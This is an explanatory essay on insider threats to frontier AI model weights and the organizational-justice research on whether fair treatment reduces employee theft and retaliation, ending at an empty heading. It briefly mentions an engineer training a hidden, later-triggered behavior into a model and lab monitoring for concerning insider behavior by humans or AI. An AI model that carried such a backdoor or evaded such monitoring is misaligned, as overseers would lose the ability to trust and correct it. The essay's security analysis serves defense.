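# Organizational justice, grievance and insider risk to model weights at frontier AI labs

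## Model weights, the people who can reach them, and the argument for fair treatment

Insider risk to model weights is the chance that someone with authorized access to an AI developer harms it, deliberately or carelessly, through the files that store a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. The risk matters most at frontier labs, companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI that train models at or near the highest current capability. Organizational justice is a term from psychology for how fairly employees believe they are treated at work. Psychologists have long studied whether unfair treatment leads employees to steal or retaliate, which raises the question of whether a lab that treated its staff more fairly would be less likely to lose its weights.

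### What a stolen copy gives away

A language model turns text into numbers and passes them through a long chain of multiplications and additions. The weights are the fixed numbers in that chain. Training sets them by adjusting each one slightly, many times, until the model's outputs improve.

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) focuses on protecting weights because they are the product of costly computing power, training data and improvements in method. The report cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids these costs but still needs computers to run the model, which RAND estimated at the time would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). The thief also needs to know the model's architecture, the structure set before training, but might be able to work it out from the weights.

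Most of a lab's safeguards no longer apply once someone copies the weights out of the lab, because they run on the lab's own servers, where software screens requests and answers, and staff can look for patterns of misuse and close accounts. The model's training to refuse dangerous requests remains in the copied weights, but Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, acknowledged in the 2025 version of its safety policy that fine-tuning, a short round of further training, probably makes such safeguards easy to bypass or remove. The lab also cannot recall a copy. According to RAND in 2024, at least one leading model had already leaked this way, and perhaps a second.

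None of this applies once a developer has published a model's weights, because guarding a particular copy no longer has any value.

### Who can reach the weights

RAND distinguished five settings in which a lab has to protect weights: training, research on trained models, the lab's own internal use, the public service, and installations that a separate organization runs. Each involves different people. Researchers fine-tune and study trained models. Infrastructure engineers run the clusters on which models train and answer queries. Administrators manage accounts, permissions and encryption keys, and may be able to grant themselves whatever access they lack. Executives seldom need the files but have the authority to order an exception. The controls that Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends for the most capable models extend to the company's own chief executive. Contractors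 can hold any of these roles. Cloud companies often own the data centers, and a customer's or partner's staff may look after an installation outside the lab.

Few of these people need a file they can copy. RAND pointed out that most uses of the weights do not require unrestricted read access, so a narrow software interface can let researchers run or test a model without giving them the weights. The lab therefore partly decides how many people could steal the weights.

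### Theft, leaks, sabotage and carelessness

An insider is anyone with authorized access to an organization's systems, premises or knowledge, contractors included. Insider risk weights the chance of harm by the damage, so a rare act can dominate it. The acts themselves differ a good deal:

- Theft means taking a copy for one's own use or for someone else, such as a rival company or a foreign government.
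- A leak means disclosing the weights, or secrets about them, to people who have no right to them. The leaker may want no money and may believe the disclosure serves the public.
- Sabotage means damaging or altering the model or the work on it. An engineer might corrupt training data, delete files, or train in a hidden behavior that appears only later.
- Carelessness covers harm without intent: a second copy on a poorly protected server, a wrong setting, a password given to an impostor.

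A grievance can motivate theft, leaks and sabotage, but even contented employees make careless mistakes. Some deliberate acts also have little to do with grievance. RAND's list of ways to steal weights includes bribery, extortion and having someone apply for a job in order to steal them, and an employee who is being blackmailed may have no complaint against the employer.

RAND's 2024 analysis covers the theft, copying or mimicry of weights, but not attacks on a model's integrity. A lab that fully met the security levels below could still be exposed to sabotage, because someone can do great harm to a model without stealing its weights.

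### The RAND security levels

Labs and policymakers mostly use the terms of RAND's 2024 report when they discuss protecting weights. RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, reviewed published cases, and listed 38 attack vectors, or routes by which an attacker might reach the weights. They sorted these into nine categories, which range from unpatched software and stolen credentials to physical break-ins, compromised suppliers and human intelligence (recruiting, coercing or planting people). They then divided attackers into five classes by resources and skill, and defined a security level (SL) to match each class.

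| Level | Attackers that a system at this level can likely stop | Includes insiders |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and untargeted mass attacks | No |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts of moderate effort | No |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, industrial spies, terrorist organizations, disgruntled employees | Yes |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies | Yes |
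| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable cyber institutions | Yes |

RAND's security levels first cover insider threats at SL3. The report leaves insiders out of SL2 while calling them "one of the biggest risks for a system at this level," so a lab can follow good industry practice throughout, reach SL2, and still be vulnerable to its own staff. It groups disgruntled employees with criminal syndicates because defending against either takes a similar investment, although the measures only partly overlap. The levels are cumulative, and insiders remain a risk at the higher ones because an intelligence service that cannot break in may try to recruit someone inside.

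The main SL3 measures against insiders are fewer people with access, interfaces that resist copying, and several independent layers of defense. RAND's overview of the level also lists four personnel measures: security training, telling staff that the lab monitors their interactions with the weights, a program for reporting security risks, and an insider threat program. The list does not include pay, fair procedure or the handling of complaints.

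The experts in the RAND report generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk and that labs should work hard to reduce it. RAND described this as an emerging consensus, though opinions about other non-digital threats varied widely. But only two of the 32 experts specialized in insider threats, and the group's agreement is a judgment about danger, not a count of incidents. RAND's feasibility scores estimate how likely a single operation is to succeed against an average technology company with only basic security, and the score for each class of actor describes the member who is best at the attack in question. The scores don't measure how likely an unhappy engineer is to attempt an attack.

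### Knowledge in people's heads

Insiders can take more than model weights. In July 2026, RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended the framework to the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. Its examples include the transformer, the architecture behind modern language models, and reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Such insights are very valuable. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months.

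The new report lists 44 attack vectors and defines five insight security levels (ISL1 to ISL5), matched to the same five classes of attacker. To protect its insights, a lab has to protect the underlying weights first and then add further measures, partly because weights can reveal some of the methods used to produce them. Insider threat programs begin at the third level (ISL3), as they do for weights, along with formal classification of information and stricter separation between teams.

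A weight file is large, and a lab can keep it in a few places. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, insights have neither advantage. The same training recipe may exist in code, in an internal document and in the memory of the people who wrote it, so a thief can copy the code, steal the document or get one of those people to talk. Many staff need to know a technique in order to apply it, and some of the most important ideas in the field are short enough to pass on in a phone call or at a party. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues mainly recommend compartmentalization, which limits how many people have a complete picture. At the highest levels this means isolated facilities, intensive vetting, and restrictions on travel and communication, all of which would change what it is like to work at a lab.

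Experts in the study rated human intelligence threats, and the exploitation of weaknesses in a lab's personnel and processes, as highly feasible for every class of attacker, including amateurs. The study had twenty participants, ten who met in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten who contributed remotely, so this is again informed opinion. Still, the ratings are consistent with the limits of access controls. An administrator can revoke a departing researcher's access to the weights in a minute but can't erase what the researcher remembers. After that, the lab depends on contracts, the law, and the researcher's willingness to keep the secret.

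Stolen weights provide a ready-to-use capability, so a resentful employee acting alone could do damage at once by releasing them. A stolen insight can improve every later model its new owner trains, but only if that owner has the computing power, data and engineers to act on it. Insights are therefore dangerous mainly in the hands of another well-equipped developer.

### What labs promise about insiders

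Frontier labs publish voluntary safety frameworks that tie stronger protections to more capable models. In 2024 RAND found that the first of these frameworks, including Anthropic's and OpenAI's, had not yet set out concrete plans for security measures. Anthropic's framework is useful to follow because the company has since changed its commitments about insiders more than once.

In October 2024 Anthropic gave a non-binding description of the controls it planned for ASL-3, the third of its "AI Safety Levels." They included a requirement that other employees approve any temporary access to weights, separation of sensitive information by team and role, and a structured insider threat program.

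Anthropic's policy in force from May 2025 listed internal employees among the attackers that the ASL-3 Security Standard should stop, but narrowed this in a footnote. The footnote promised robust controls against "basic" insider risk and put "sophisticated" insiders out of scope. The policy defined these groups by access rather than skill. Basic insiders had neither standing nor temporary access to systems that process model weights, while sophisticated insiders had standing access or could request temporary access. An ordinary researcher with a grudge and a working login therefore counted as sophisticated, and the standard did not cover the people best placed to take the weights. The previous version had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders." The access controls planned in 2024 apply to anyone who asks for the weights, but Anthropic could declare the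 standard met without showing that those controls would stop a sophisticated insider.

In version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (February 2026), Anthropic dropped fixed lists of controls for future models, which it had come to regard as too rigid. The policy instead describes the argument a developer should be able to make about the risk from its systems. It also separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. GovAI, a research organization that studies AI governance, reports in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic had earlier committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place in time. Anthropic now says of the industry-wide recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

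Version 3.4, which took effect on July 8, 2026, keeps that division and has provisions that bear on insiders on both sides of it. For models that could help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, which, as last defined, did not cover insiders with access to the weights. The strongest language is in the industry-wide recommendations and applies at a higher threshold, to AI that can automate or dramatically speed up research. Anthropic recommends that a developer of such AI make a strong argument that even malicious employees with the highest level of access could not use it to do catastrophic harm on a significantly greater scale. This recommendation covers everyone up to the chief executive. At the same threshold, Anthropic itself plans to keep complete, central logs of all critical AI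 development and use AI systems to search them for signs of trouble, including "concerning behavior by insiders," human or AI.

Anthropic's published goals, revised in October 2026, are to move toward such monitoring by January 1, 2027 and to broadly harden its internal systems by July 1, 2027. The company calls these public goals, not hard commitments, and it has already moved the date of one other security project to put resources elsewhere.

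The policy contains measures familiar from the study of organizational justice. Staff can report breaches anonymously, and Anthropic promises to protect them from retaliation and not to use non-disparagement agreements to keep people from raising safety concerns in public. Anthropic presents these measures as a matter of accountability and does not claim that employees who have somewhere to take a complaint are less likely to become a security problem.

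### The argument for fairness as a security measure

RAND's benchmarks and Anthropic's plans mostly limit what an insider can do or raise the chance of catching one. Positive deterrence, by contrast, means lowering insider risk through management practices that make staff want to act in the organization's interest. The case for using it to protect weights has five premises.

1. Perceived unfairness makes people readier to harm their employer.
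2. Grievance lies behind a material share of serious insider incidents. (A grievance is a belief that an identifiable party has wronged one and has not put the wrong right.)
3. This carries over to model weights at AI labs.
4. Labs can reduce grievance.
5. Doing so lowers the risk enough to be worth its cost beside access controls.

If all five hold, labs should spend money and management time on fairness as part of security. A lab may have other good reasons to treat people well, and those still apply even if the argument fails.

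The argument for fair treatment could fail in several ways. Unfair treatment might lead people to take office supplies and work slowly but have no effect on rare, grave crimes. Serious insiders might act mainly for money, out of conviction or under pressure from a foreign state, in which case better management would deter only a few of them. Lab employees are unusually well paid and can easily find other jobs, and people who can leave on good terms may have less reason to retaliate. But many of these employees care a great deal about how AI affects the world, and a dispute over that is harder to settle with a raise. Managers may also be unable to prevent some grievances, since a lab with scarce computing power has to turn down most requests for it.

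Fair treatment may lower the risk of theft, but whether the reduction is large enough depends on how many people can copy the weights, how likely each is to steal them, and how much of that likelihood better treatment removes. Suppose that *N* people can copy the weights and that each independently has a probability *p* of stealing them in a given year. The chance of at least one theft is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*, or about *Np* when *Np* is small. If *g* is the share of *p* that comes from grievance, and better treatment removes a fraction *r* of that share, the chance falls to about *Np*(1 − *gr*).

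In an invented example, 100 people have access to the weights and each has a one in 10,000 chance of stealing them in a given year, so the yearly chance of a theft is about 1%. If grievance accounts for 30% of that risk (*g*) and better management removes a fifth of the grievance share (*r*), the chance falls to 0.94%. Halving the number of people with access lowers it to 0.5%. Fairness looks like a minor measure on these figures, but the actual result depends on *g* and *r*, which have to be estimated from evidence. The comparison also depends on the asset, because a lab can cut the number of people who can copy a file much more easily than the number who know how it trains its models. Fair treatment can also affect the administrators and executives whom technical limits restrain least.

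In the formula, *N* and *p* are independent, but in a real lab they may not be. Researchers who lose access to a model they helped build may take it as a sign of distrust, so reducing *N* could raise *p*.

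## Organizational justice: kinds of perceived unfairness and their effect on theft and retaliation

The argument for fair treatment assumes that perceived unfairness makes people more willing to harm their employer. Psychologists who study organizational justice define an act as just if most people see it as just (Colquitt, Conlon and colleagues, 2001, *Justice at the Millennium*). A lab's employees can therefore feel cheated by a pay policy that an outsider would defend.

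Researchers divide justice into kinds according to what the employee is judging:

- Distributive justice is the perceived fairness of outcomes, such as pay, equity, credit for a discovery or a share of computing power.
- Procedural justice is the perceived fairness of the way decisions are made, including the chance to be heard and to appeal.
- Interactional justice is the perceived fairness of personal treatment. It has an interpersonal side (respect and courtesy) and an informational side (honest and adequate explanation).

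A researcher whose request for computing power is denied might think the allocation itself unfair, object that the leader of a rival project made the decision, resent a contemptuous reply, or suspect that the stated reason was false. These complaints often occur together. *Justice at the Millennium, a Decade Later* (Colquitt, Scott and colleagues, 2013) found correlations of 0.37 to 0.64 between employees' ratings of the different kinds of fairness, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 or −1 means a perfect one.

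### Equity and the comparison with a colleague

The standard account of fair pay comes from J. Stacy Adams, a psychologist at General Electric. Adams (1963), in *Toward an Understanding of Inequity*, divided the exchange between employee and employer into inputs and outcomes. Inputs are whatever employees believe they contribute and expect a return for, such as skill, experience and effort. Outcomes are what they get back, including pay, status and the interest of the work itself. Employees then compare themselves with another person or group, usually a co-worker. Later researchers write the comparison as two ratios, and equity holds when they match:

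own outcomes ÷ own inputs = the other person's outcomes ÷ the other person's inputs

If two engineers at a lab each contribute 10 units of input, but one earns $1 million a year and the other $5 million, the first earns $100,000 per unit and the second $500,000. Doubling both salaries would still leave the first engineer with a fifth as much per unit as the second, so a larger salary does not in itself remove the inequity. At the original salaries, raising the first engineer's pay to $5 million would remove it. The perceived inequity would also disappear if the first engineer came to believe that the second contributed 50 units, since both would then appear to earn $100,000 per unit.

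The engineer might instead compare themselves with a former classmate who earns $150,000 at a university for the same input, which would make $1 million look more than generous. Adams treated the choice of comparison as a separate problem that researchers had only begun to study. A physicist might compare themselves with an organic chemist of the same academic generation, and some people compare their present job with the one they had six months earlier. A lab can influence these comparisons, for example by keeping salaries secret, but it can't dictate them.

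Inputs are just as subjective. Adams reported a colleague's observation of clerks at a French bank, some born in Paris and some in the provinces, who did the same work for the same wages. The Parisians were dissatisfied because they thought a Parisian upbringing deserved extra pay. The bank knew where its clerks came from but didn't think birthplace should affect their wages. A similar disagreement could arise between a researcher who considers a model largely their own invention and a manager who credits it to two hundred people.

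Under Adams's theory, the engineer on $5 million should feel inequity too, but Adams expected people to tolerate more overpayment than underpayment because they can put a surplus down to good fortune. People seem to tolerate little underpayment. Adams cited observations of British workers who had an active sense of grievance, and often wanted to change jobs, when their pay was 10% below the level they considered right.

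### Voice, the six rules and personal treatment

People also care how a decision is made. In research published in 1975, the psychologist John Thibaut and the legal scholar Laurens Walker studied how parties to a dispute judge legal procedures. Disputants were willing to give a third party control over the verdict as long as they kept control over the process, meaning the presentation of their own arguments. Researchers now call this the voice effect, and Colquitt and colleagues describe it as one of the most replicated findings in the field.

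The psychologist Gerald Leventhal extended the idea from courts to organizations and set out six rules a procedure should meet for people to see it as fair. The examples in the table are invented.

| Rule | What it requires | How a lab might break it when it allocates computing power |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | The same procedure for everyone, and over time | One team gets its requests approved in a chat message, while others must write a proposal |
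| Bias suppression | Decision-makers with no stake in the result | The head of a competing project makes the decision |
| Accuracy | Correct information | The committee relies on an old estimate of what the experiment would cost |
| Correctability | A way to reverse a bad decision | Nobody can appeal |
| Representativeness | Attention to the views of the groups affected | The committee never consults the safety researchers |
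| Ethicality | Conformity with prevailing moral standards | A manager rewards a team for exaggerating its results |

In 1986 Robert Bies and Joseph Moag added the quality of personal treatment to the kinds of organizational justice. A manager can apply excellent rules rudely. Brockner and Wiesenfeld (1996), in *An integrative framework*, say the quality of treatment depends on whether those in charge explain their reasons clearly and adequately, and whether they treat the people affected with dignity.

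Colquitt and colleagues estimated in 2001 how much each of these ideas helps to predict whether people call a procedure fair. Voice alone accounted for 26% of the variation in these judgments. Leventhal's rules added 21 percentage points, and personal treatment 6 more. But the fairness of the outcome alone accounted for 33%, and voice had almost no separate effect once the analysis included the outcome and all the other factors. People judge a procedure partly by what they get from it, so researchers who lose an appeal at a lab are likely to think less of its appeals process.

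### Job satisfaction and broken promises

Job satisfaction is an overall reaction to one's job, while a sense of injustice is a more specific complaint. People who feel fairly treated tend to be more satisfied. In the 2001 analysis, satisfaction correlated at 0.46 with distributive justice, 0.51 with procedural justice, and somewhat less with fair personal treatment. But an engineer may love the work and still resent someone else taking credit for it, and a bored colleague may have no complaint about fairness.

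The kind of unfairness can matter for theft. *Correlates of Employee Theft*, a survey of staff at 18 fast food restaurants that had a theft problem, compared several possible predictors of how much theft employees observed. Perceived procedural justice and employees' views of how deviant theft was helped to predict it. Job satisfaction and the perceived fairness of pay and personal treatment did not. A lab's ordinary staff satisfaction survey could therefore miss the attitudes most relevant to security.

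A psychological contract is an employee's belief about what employer and employee owe each other, much of it unwritten. A breach occurs when the employee believes that the employer has failed to deliver. Employees judge a breach against what they believe they were promised, whereas in equity theory they compare themselves with other people. Suppose a lab tells recruits that they will be free to publish their research and then keeps all of it secret. The lab treats them all alike, so there is no inequity in Adams's sense, but it has broken its promise to every one of them. The engineer on $1 million may have the opposite complaint, having received what the lab promised but less than a colleague.

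Colquitt and colleagues noted in 2013 that researchers had rarely linked psychological contracts to perceptions of justice. The effect sizes below therefore don't measure what happens when a lab breaks a promise. Broken promises could be the more serious complaint among people who joined because of the lab's stated purpose.

### Greenberg's pay-cut study

The best-known evidence that unfairness causes theft comes from three factories in the midwestern United States, where one company made small mechanical parts. After losing two large contracts, the company cut pay by 15% for ten weeks at two of the plants instead of laying workers off. The third plant did not depend on those contracts and kept its normal pay. Greenberg (1990), in *Employee Theft as a Reaction to Underpayment Inequity*, followed all three plants from ten weeks before the cut until ten weeks after it ended.

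At one plant, the company president met with the workers for about 90 minutes. The president said everyone would share the cut, showed charts of the company's cash flow, repeatedly expressed regret, and answered questions for an hour. At the other, a vice president announced the cut in about 15 minutes, gave the lost contracts as the reason, did not apologize, and offered to take one or two questions before leaving to catch a plane. Greenberg randomly assigned the two meetings to the plants.

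Each week, headquarters staff who did not know the hypothesis counted the inventory outside working hours. They calculated the percentage of tools and supplies missing after allowing for sales, waste, normal use and depreciation. Losses at the three plants did not differ significantly before or after the pay cut. During the cut, losses averaged 3.7% at the plant with normal pay, 5.7% at the plant given the full explanation and 8.9% at the plant given the curt one. Twelve of the 52 workers then employed at the plant given the curt explanation resigned during those ten weeks, compared with one person at the other two plants combined.

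Compared with the normal-pay plant, losses were 2.0 points higher where the president explained the cut and 5.2 points higher where the vice president did. The way the cut was announced could account for up to three fifths of the increase at the vice president's plant. The president's explanation took about an hour.

The questionnaires complicate this. On a scale from 20 to 90, the average rating of pay fairness at the badly informed plant fell from 57 to 40, as equity theory would lead one to expect. At the well-informed plant it hardly moved, from 61 to 60, and yet theft still rose. Some of the stealing must have had a cause that the fairness questions did not pick up, perhaps simply the loss of income. (The paper also contains an apparent labeling error: it lists the higher scores for understanding the pay decision against the badly informed plant, contrary to its own text.)

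Greenberg acknowledged weaknesses in the design. The study randomly assigned two plants, not individual workers, so an existing difference between the plants, such as looser norms about stealing, might explain part of the gap. However, losses fell back once pay returned to normal, which counts against any lasting difference between them. The two meetings differed in length, information, remorse and the rank of the speaker, and the study cannot show which of these mattered. Greenberg also could not trace missing goods to particular people, so nobody knows whether the workers who felt most wronged were the ones who stole.

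The data also fit two motives. Workers may have been taking what they thought the company owed them, or they may have wanted to hurt it whether or not they gained. With model weights, these motives would lead to different crimes, because someone who wants compensation needs a buyer or a use for the weights, while someone who wants to hurt the lab only has to publish them.

### Theft in the laboratory

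Greenberg then ran an experiment, which avoids the problem of differences between factories. *Stealing in the Name of Justice* (1993) tested whether information and personal treatment affect how people react to underpayment. According to a short teaching summary, 1Cademy's *Greenberg's (1993) Study on Procedural Justice and Employee Theft*, students were more likely to take money beyond what they were told they were due if the explanation of their pay was brief and unhelpful than if it was thorough. The same pattern as in the factories appeared among people with no history with the employer, though the sums were what a student earns for a task and nobody risked a career.

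Two later experiments by John, Loewenstein and Rick tested the effect of comparing oneself with other people. According to *Employees Might Cheat More for Less*, an article from the Connecticut business association CBIA, participants in the first experiment received either 5 or 25 cents for each answer they reported as correct. If greed were the only motive, those on 25 cents would be expected to cheat more. But when the pay rates were public, those on 5 cents cheated more often, although each lie earned them only a fifth as much, the same ratio as between the two engineers.

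### When unfair pay leads to retaliation

Many people who feel underpaid do nothing about it. In *The Green-Eyed Monster Strikes Back*, a thesis on envy and theft at work, Wilkin (2011) points out that distributive justice does not consistently predict theft, and the restaurant survey found that it had no effect. A plausible reason is that the effect of unfair pay depends on the circumstances.

Skarlicki and Folger (1997), in *Retaliation in the Workplace*, studied how employees retaliated against unfair treatment at a factory in the south central United States. They asked two groups of shop-floor workers for examples of how colleagues had struck back. Seventeen acts came up in both groups, ranging from deliberately damaging equipment and taking supplies home to gossiping about the boss, taking long lunch breaks and giving a co-worker the silent treatment. They then surveyed 240 other employees,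 of whom 167 gave usable answers. Each employee rated how fairly they were treated, and a randomly chosen colleague on the same shift reported how often that employee had done each of the 17 things in the past month.

Employees who perceived less justice of any kind retaliated more, with correlations of −0.44 for distributive, −0.53 for procedural and −0.54 for interactional justice. Unfair pay was significantly associated with more retaliation only among employees who rated both the company's procedures and their supervisor's treatment of them as poor. Skarlicki and Folger concluded that fair procedures and considerate supervisors can substitute for each other.

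If this holds at a lab, the engineer on $1 million is unlikely to retaliate as long as the engineer trusts the process that sets pay, or has a manager who is honest and respectful about the gap. The lab could then protect itself without equalizing pay. However, the three-way pattern is tentative, because it comes from a single factory and explained only 3 percentage points more of the variation than simpler terms did. There is more support for the general finding that people react worst to a bad outcome when a bad process comes with it, for which Skarlicki and Folger cite more than 40 sets of data.

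### The size of the effect across studies

A meta-analysis averages the results of many studies, usually giving larger samples more weight. The main meta-analyses here are two by Colquitt and colleagues, from 2001 and 2013. The 2001 paper covered 183 studies and included a category of "negative reactions" such as theft and retaliation. The 2013 paper drew on 493 independent samples, some of which measured counterproductive work behavior, meaning intentional acts that hinder an organization's goals, from lateness and verbal abuse to theft and sabotage. The corrected figures in the table adjust for imprecision in the questionnaires, which makes raw correlations too small.

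| Kind of justice | Correlation with negative reactions (2001) | Correlation with counterproductive behavior (2013) | 2013 figure, corrected | Samples (people) in 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distributive | −0.26 | −0.22 | −0.26 | 24 (5,112) |
| Procedural | −0.27 | −0.23 | −0.28 | 30 (6,455) |
| Interpersonal | −0.30 | −0.20 | −0.24 | 10 (2,043) |
| Informational | −0.29 | −0.23 | −0.29 | 9 (1,974) |

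These correlations are about half the size of those at the factory Skarlicki and Folger studied, and they are averages over very different workplaces. In the 2013 analysis, the middle 80% of corrected values for procedural justice ran from −0.47 to −0.09, so unfairness seems to matter a good deal in some organizations and hardly at all in others. Nobody has established where frontier labs fall in that range.

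In the master's thesis *Counterproductive Work Behaviors, Justice, and Affect*, Cochran (2014) separated misconduct into types, including theft and sabotage, and again found less of it where employees perceived more justice. The averages therefore reflect more than lateness.

Researchers disagree about why unfairness has this effect. One theory is that fairness is part of an exchange, in which employees return good treatment with good conduct. Colquitt and colleagues found that trust, commitment and perceived organizational support (the belief that an organization values its staff) helped explain why fairly treated employees work harder and help more, but not why they misbehave less, which emotion explained better. A 2022 meta-analysis by Liang, Nishioka and colleagues also found that negative emotion best explained why employees mistreated by a leader behave badly, while moral outrage at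 injustice did not explain it. Cochran's results for emotion were inconsistent, though. The newest of these analyses, *Disentangling the relational approach to organizational justice* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2024), compared exchange with identity, meaning how far people see themselves as part of a group or relationship. Across 105 samples with nearly 30,000 people, identity accounted for more of the effect on counterproductive behavior.

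The risk to model weights depends partly on how unfairness leads people to retaliate. An angry person can damage a machine on the spot, but anger fades, and copying a large, well-guarded file may take weeks of preparation. If unfairness works mainly through passing emotion, it should influence planned crimes less than impulsive ones, unless something keeps the anger alive. If it works by weakening an employee's identification with the lab, the danger may last longer, because someone who no longer feels part of the lab has also lost a reason to protect it.

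### Self-report and the direction of cause

In much of this research, employees report both their treatment and their own misconduct in one questionnaire. Many will not admit to theft even anonymously, which hides part of any real effect. A resentful or gloomy person may rate everything negatively, which creates a correlation even where unfair treatment has no effect on misconduct. These errors bias the results in opposite directions, and no one knows how far they cancel out.

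Greenberg counted inventory, and Skarlicki and Folger asked colleagues, so neither study relied on people reporting their own behavior. Both found substantial effects, so self-report can't fully explain the link between perceived unfairness and theft or retaliation. Colleagues' reports can also be biased, because colleagues may read retaliation into the conduct of someone they have heard complaining. Skarlicki and Folger concede that nobody can observe intent.

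Correlations also don't show what causes what. Someone who already steals has a reason to decide that the employer deserves it, and someone disciplined for misconduct may well call the manager unfair. A hostile temperament could produce both the complaint and the offense. Only experiments and events imposed from outside can separate these possibilities, and here they show that unfair treatment does cause some people to take things they otherwise would not have taken. Theft rose after the pay cut and subsided when the company restored pay. In the laboratory, the experimenters decided who got the worse explanation or the lower rate.

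### What a modest correlation means for a rare act

The acts in all these studies were common and mostly small. Skarlicki and Folger chose not to study theft or sabotage alone, because rare acts are very hard to predict from attitudes. Stealing model weights is far rarer than anything on their list.

A correlation of −0.25, in the middle of the 2013 estimates, means that perceived fairness is associated with about 6% of the variation in misconduct (0.25 squared). A correlation this small can still matter for rare acts, as a simple model illustrates. Suppose employees' underlying readiness to harm the lab follows a bell curve and has a correlation of 0.25 with perceived unfairness, and that only the most extreme one in 10,000 steals the weights in a given year, the same invented rate as in the earlier example.

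The model then gives a yearly rate of about 1.7 in 10,000 for employees whose sense of unfairness is one standard deviation above average, a level that roughly one person in six exceeds. For employees one standard deviation below average, the rate is about 0.2 in 10,000, or one-eighth as high. Even so, perceived unfairness is no use for picking out individuals, because a lab that put the higher-risk employees under surveillance would have to watch nearly 6,000 of them for each thief.

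If unfairness is the cause, and a lab improved perceptions of fairness across its whole staff by half a standard deviation, the rate would fall from 1 in 10,000 to about 0.6 in 10,000. In the earlier formula, *Np*(1 − *gr*), *gr* would be 0.4, compared with 0.06 in the first example. Better treatment would then reduce the risk nearly as much as halving the number of people with access.

That result assumes that stealing weights is an extreme form of the same behavior as taking supplies home. There is some reason to doubt this. Taking a box of screws requires no plan, and the worst penalty is losing the job. Someone who steals weights has to get past technical controls, probably conceal the theft, and risk prison. They also have to accept possible harm to people who never wronged them, which makes the theft a poor fit for retaliation over pay. If serious thieves act from motives other than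 grievance, the true correlation for this crime could be zero, in which case *g* would also be zero.

None of these studies covered a crime like the theft of model weights, so they cannot settle which of the two pictures is right. They establish the premise for minor theft and everyday retaliation, and make it plausible for the theft of weights. Only the histories of people who committed comparable crimes can show whether grievance played a part.

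### Factory workers and wealthy researchers

Greenberg's workers were 28 years old on average and had left school after about 11 years. A 15% pay cut may have made it hard for them to pay rent. Financial need is one possible reason theft rose even at the plant where workers were well informed about the cut, but it hardly applies to researchers at frontier labs. The part of the effect that depended on the explanation might still apply, because equity theory concerns relative pay at any level and a person with no money worries can still feel insulted.

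A little evidence comes from outside factories and restaurants. *The Mediating Role of Discrete Emotions* surveyed 508 people at telecom and IT companies in Pakistan about the fairness of an annual raise. The results fit a model in which unfair raises provoke particular emotions, which then lead to counterproductive behavior. The respondents were office workers in a technical industry, but their incomes and job offers were still very far from those of AI researchers.

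Lab employees' job offers may matter more than their incomes. Almost a quarter of the poorly informed workers in Greenberg's study quit within ten weeks, and Greenberg suggested that those with alternatives may have resigned while those without stayed and stole. If so, lab employees should be especially likely to respond to unfairness by leaving, since a rival will usually hire them. That would lower the risk to weights, as long as the lab revokes their access promptly. It would do much less to protect training methods, which a researcher who resigns in anger can take to a rival.

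## Grievance: how it forms, and how often it lies behind insider incidents

Unfair treatment can lead people to steal tools from a factory or cash from an experimenter, but stealing model weights is a much more serious act. The second premise of the argument for fair treatment is that grievance lies behind a material share of serious insider incidents. Researchers have mostly tested this by looking for grievance among insiders who were caught. They find it in most sabotage cases but in a minority of theft and espionage cases.

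### From dissatisfaction to intent

Dissatisfaction is ordinary unhappiness with a job, and it may be nobody's fault. An engineer at a lab may dislike the hours, for example. If a manager leaves the engineer's name off a paper and refuses to discuss it, the engineer has a grievance. Disgruntlement is lasting hostility towards the employer that grows out of a grievance. Intent is the decision to commit a particular harmful act. Most disgruntled engineers never make that decision, and an engineer who takes a bribe can make it without any grievance.

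Studies of insiders measure different things from this list, so their percentages are hard to compare. The best-known figures come from the US Secret Service and CERT, a computer security program at Carnegie Mellon University. Their *Insider Threat Study* (Keeney, Kowalski and colleagues, 2005) examined 49 incidents of computer sabotage at American companies and public bodies between 1996 and 2002. It found that 85% of the insiders had held a grievance beforehand, nearly always about work. Other people had seen only 57% of the insiders as disgruntled, so roughly a quarter or more had a grievance without seeming disgruntled to others.

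### Why most aggrieved employees do no serious harm

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that people can leave or complain when an organization lets them down. Lang (2022), in *Seven (Science-Based) Commandments for Understanding and Countering Insider Threats*, writes that employees who believe their employer has broken its side of their psychological contract often put in less effort, behave badly in small ways or resign. They become a serious insider threat only in extreme cases.

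Lang's figures on espionage give a rough idea of how few aggrieved people become spies. The United States has convicted a little over 200 spies since the Second World War, while more than 20 million people held security clearances, or about one spy per 100,000 clearance holders. If one clearance holder in ten had a serious grievance at some point, which is probably too low an estimate, and grievance drove every one of the spies, then only about one aggrieved person in 10,000 became a known spy.

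There are several plausible reasons for this. A complaint sometimes resolves the grievance. Resigning usually harms the employee less than taking revenge would, especially if they have other offers. Few employees have access to anything whose loss would seriously hurt the employer, and those who do would often harm colleagues they like by using it. Many people also think revenge would be wrong.

However, people can still do harm after they leave. Of the saboteurs that Keeney and colleagues studied, 59% were former employees or contractors, and more than a third of those had resigned. One was a software installation and support technician at a small company who, before resigning, emailed a colleague about possibly "pummeling" the owner. The owner let the technician keep an email account as a paying customer. Several weeks later, the technician used secretly created accounts to change the company's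 administrative passwords and delete its entire billing system.

### The critical path to a hostile act

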